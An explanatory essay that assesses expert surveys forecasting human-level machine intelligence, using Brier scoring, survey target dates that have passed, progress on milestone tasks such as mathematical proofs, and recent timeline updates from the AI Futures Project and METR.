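By early December 2026, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had not arrived, and the end of 2027 was a little over a year away. The outcome on that date will provide little evidence about whether 10% was a good forecast, because a 10% chance that HLMI arrives by then is also a 90% chance that it does not.

### Scoring a 10% forecast

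Forecasters commonly grade a prediction by its squared error, also called the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if HLMI has not arrived by the end of 2027 and 0.81 if it has. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, which is much worse than 0.01 and much better than 0.81.

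A poor forecast can easily score well on a single event. If HLMI does not arrive, a forecast of 1% would score 0.0001, better than the survey's score, and a forecast of zero would get a perfect score. Neither result would show that the lower forecast was closer to the true probability, because HLMI would probably not have arrived even if that probability was 10%.

The score is more useful over many forecasts. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecast of p scores (p − q)² + q(1 − q) on average, which is lowest when p equals q. When the true chance is 10%, forecasts of 10% average 0.090 and forecasts of 1% average 0.098, a difference too small to detect in a handful of events.

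If HLMI does not arrive by the end of 2027, that will only slightly favor a 1% forecast over a 10% one, because the result is only 1.1 times as likely under the 1% forecast (99% against 90%). It would take about 32 independent results like this to favor the lower forecast by 20 to 1. An arrival would be more informative, since it would favor 10% over 1% by 10 to 1. But it would also favor a 50% forecast over the survey's 10% by 5 to 1, and critics would reasonably ask why the experts had not expected it.

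### The 10% dates that have passed

Two earlier surveys gave dates for a 10% chance of HLMI that have now passed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the answers of 170 people surveyed in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom invited the attendees of two sets of conferences, the members of a Greek association of AI researchers, and 100 of the most-cited authors in the field. The median date for a 10% chance of HLMI was 2022, and the medians for the four groups ranged from 2020 to 2024.

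Müller and Bostrom's 10% date was 2022, but no machine met even their looser definition of HLMI at the end of that year. The 2016 ESPAI's 10% date, 2025, has also passed without HLMI.

If each milestone had a 10% chance of being reached by late 2026, most likely neither would have been. The chance of that would be 81% if the two were independent and 90% if they were always reached or missed together. The true figure is probably in between, because the milestones are similar and slow progress in the field would have delayed both. The record so far therefore gives almost no reason to think that the researchers were overconfident.

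A more serious worry is that experts might always predict that human-level AI is about the same number of years away. Müller and Bostrom note that predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever one asks. The 50% dates in their own survey (2040) and in the 2023 ESPAI (24 years away) fit this pattern. But the 50% date was 45 years away in the 2016 ESPAI and 37 years away in the 2022 round, so the predicted date has not simply moved later as time passed.

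### Milestones that can be checked sooner

Each of the 39 narrower tasks in the 2023 survey received around 250 estimates. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year if it chose to. Unlike the definition of HLMI, this one does not require the machine to be cheaper than a person.

Grace and colleagues list six tasks with 50% dates more than ten years away. Four of them appear below, with one that respondents expected much sooner:

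| Task | 50% date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-unsolved mathematical problem | 2050 (27 years) | Very probably met |
| Prove new theorems fit for top journals | 2045 (22 years) | Partly met |
| Research and write a machine-learning paper | 2042 (19 years) | Uncertain |
| Wire a new home | 2040 (17 years) | No known demonstration |
| Build a payment-processing website | 2028 or earlier | Probably met |

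For the unsolved problem, the machine receives a list of long-standing open questions, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and must "solve one without more input from humans". On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is one of the Millennium Prize problems. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model, Claude, and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

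This proof does not meet the condition about human input, because Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

The second result is a better candidate. On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself, and the paper gives a counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. Checking a finished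 proof doesn't contribute to finding it, so the condition would fail only if someone had steered the model beforehand. Even then, a laboratory that had come so close could probably get the result without steering within a year, which is all the survey's definition of feasibility requires.

So the milestone very probably arrived about 24 years before its 50% date. The forecast left some chance of an early solution, so this doesn't strictly contradict it. If the chance of success were the same every year, a 50% chance within 27 years would imply about a 7% chance within three. The survey's pooled curve may have a different shape, but a result this early should still count as a surprise.

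To meet the theorem milestone, AI must routinely and autonomously prove results that top journals would publish today, "including generating the theorems to prove". The two proofs leave little doubt that AI can produce mathematics of that quality. But both answer questions that people had posed long before, so they are not evidence that AI can choose new theorems worth proving.

The evidence on machine-learning papers is more mixed. The machine is given a one-sentence research question and must, again without further help, carry out a study that helps to answer it and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a review from July 2026, concludes that automated researchers write fluent papers "whose claims resist auditing". The writing therefore seems achievable, but the quality of the research is hard to establish. Acceptance by a conference would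 not prove that the research is sound, since fluent writing can mislead reviewers too.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* also suggests why AI advanced first in mathematics. AI systems can train on their own output when the answers can be checked, as in mathematics and code, but this works less well elsewhere. A computer can check a proof line by line, but it has no equivalent way to check whether an experiment was well designed or whether its results support the conclusion.

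In the house-wiring task, a machine must physically install the wiring, given only a short instruction and the information about the house that an electrician would get. No laboratory appears to have shown a robot doing this. That is consistent with the forecast, because the 50% date is still 14 years away, but it reverses the order that respondents expected. They thought house wiring would become feasible ten years before a machine solved a great mathematical problem.

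The website task requires a machine to build a whole site from specifications, including secure payments, without further help. The evidence on this task is indirect. In April, three members of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity" and had improved faster than the three had expected (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

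### What an early milestone implies about HLMI

HLMI requires machines to do every task, so a machine that could prove the Riemann hypothesis but couldn't wire a house would not qualify. The date of HLMI therefore depends on the last task machines learn to do, and a mathematics forecast that was 24 years too late does not show that the HLMI forecast is also too late.

Checking the forecasts in 2026 also introduces a bias. A task with a 50% date of 2040 or later may already have arrived early, but it cannot be late until that date has passed. Every forecast in this group that has resolved so far must therefore look too cautious, even if half of the tasks eventually arrive late.

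Respondents gave the unsolved mathematical problem the latest date of all 39 tasks, yet it is one of the first difficult tasks that AI has completed. They were evidently poor at judging which tasks are hard, which should reduce confidence in their HLMI dates. HLMI could come earlier than they forecast if other intellectual work is also easier for machines than they thought, or a task they considered fairly easy could delay it for years.

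### AI researchers as forecasters

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no unusual forecasting skill among their respondents, who are experts in AI. They cite research in which specialists performed poorly when predicting developments in their own subjects. They also note that when answers differ as widely as these do, only a few can be close to the truth. Respondents may not have realized how widely they disagreed. Of 671 who compared themselves with the typical AI researcher on the timing of HLMI, only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot".

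The answers also changed in ways that are hard to reconcile. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The date for proving publishable theorems barely changed, with a margin of error of about seven years either way, while the date for automating the job of AI researcher moved about 22 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 seem to have changed researchers' general impression of AI, and their view of their own jobs, far more than their view of most individual tasks.

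Grace and colleagues defend surveying AI researchers by saying that they know the technology and have watched it develop, so they are among the people best placed to make an educated guess. They add that the average of many unreliable guesses can be fairly accurate. But averaging helps only when people's mistakes cancel out. Most of the field appears to have made the same mistake about mathematics, and a larger survey would just have measured that mistake more precisely.

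Grace's better argument, in AI Impacts' answers to critics, is that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that chooses between rushing a technology and regulating it is already acting on a guess about how large the benefits and harms will be. She argues that the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of the official who decides. She does not claim that the survey's guesses are reliable, and would rather they prompt more careful analysis than have people act on the exact numbers.

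### Later forecasts

The fourth ESPAI surveyed researchers again in 2024 and would provide the most direct comparison. In October 2025, AI Impacts described the results as "coming soon", but it does not appear to have published them by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether researchers still give HLMI a 10% chance by 2027.

The AI Futures Project publishes more frequent forecasts than the survey, made by a few people who study the question closely. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, its members Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of very rapid progress. In February they found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the figure to about 75%.

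The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches that point when it would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

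The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

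The main reason was an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

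However, METR's estimate is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. At the bottom of that range, AI itself would contribute a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, and much of the case for such a large revision would disappear. The group's other methods gave dates from early 2027 to mid-2028, but several also depend on METR's estimate or on what AI companies report about their own productivity. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they warn that their modeling may contain errors.

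The same update gives a 35% to 65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. This is higher than the survey's 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, but the milestones differ. The group describes TED-AI as better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work, which suggests that the group mainly means desk work. HLMI also includes manual work and requires machines to do the work more cheaply than people.

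The two forecasts can therefore both be right. HLMI would more or less require TED-AI, so a 10% chance of HLMI by the end of 2027 fits the group's range if HLMI would have a 15% to 29% chance of arriving by then, given that TED-AI does. Even those percentages may be too high, since a TED-AI system that first appeared in the autumn of 2027 would have only weeks to produce robots that could wire a house for less than an electrician charges.
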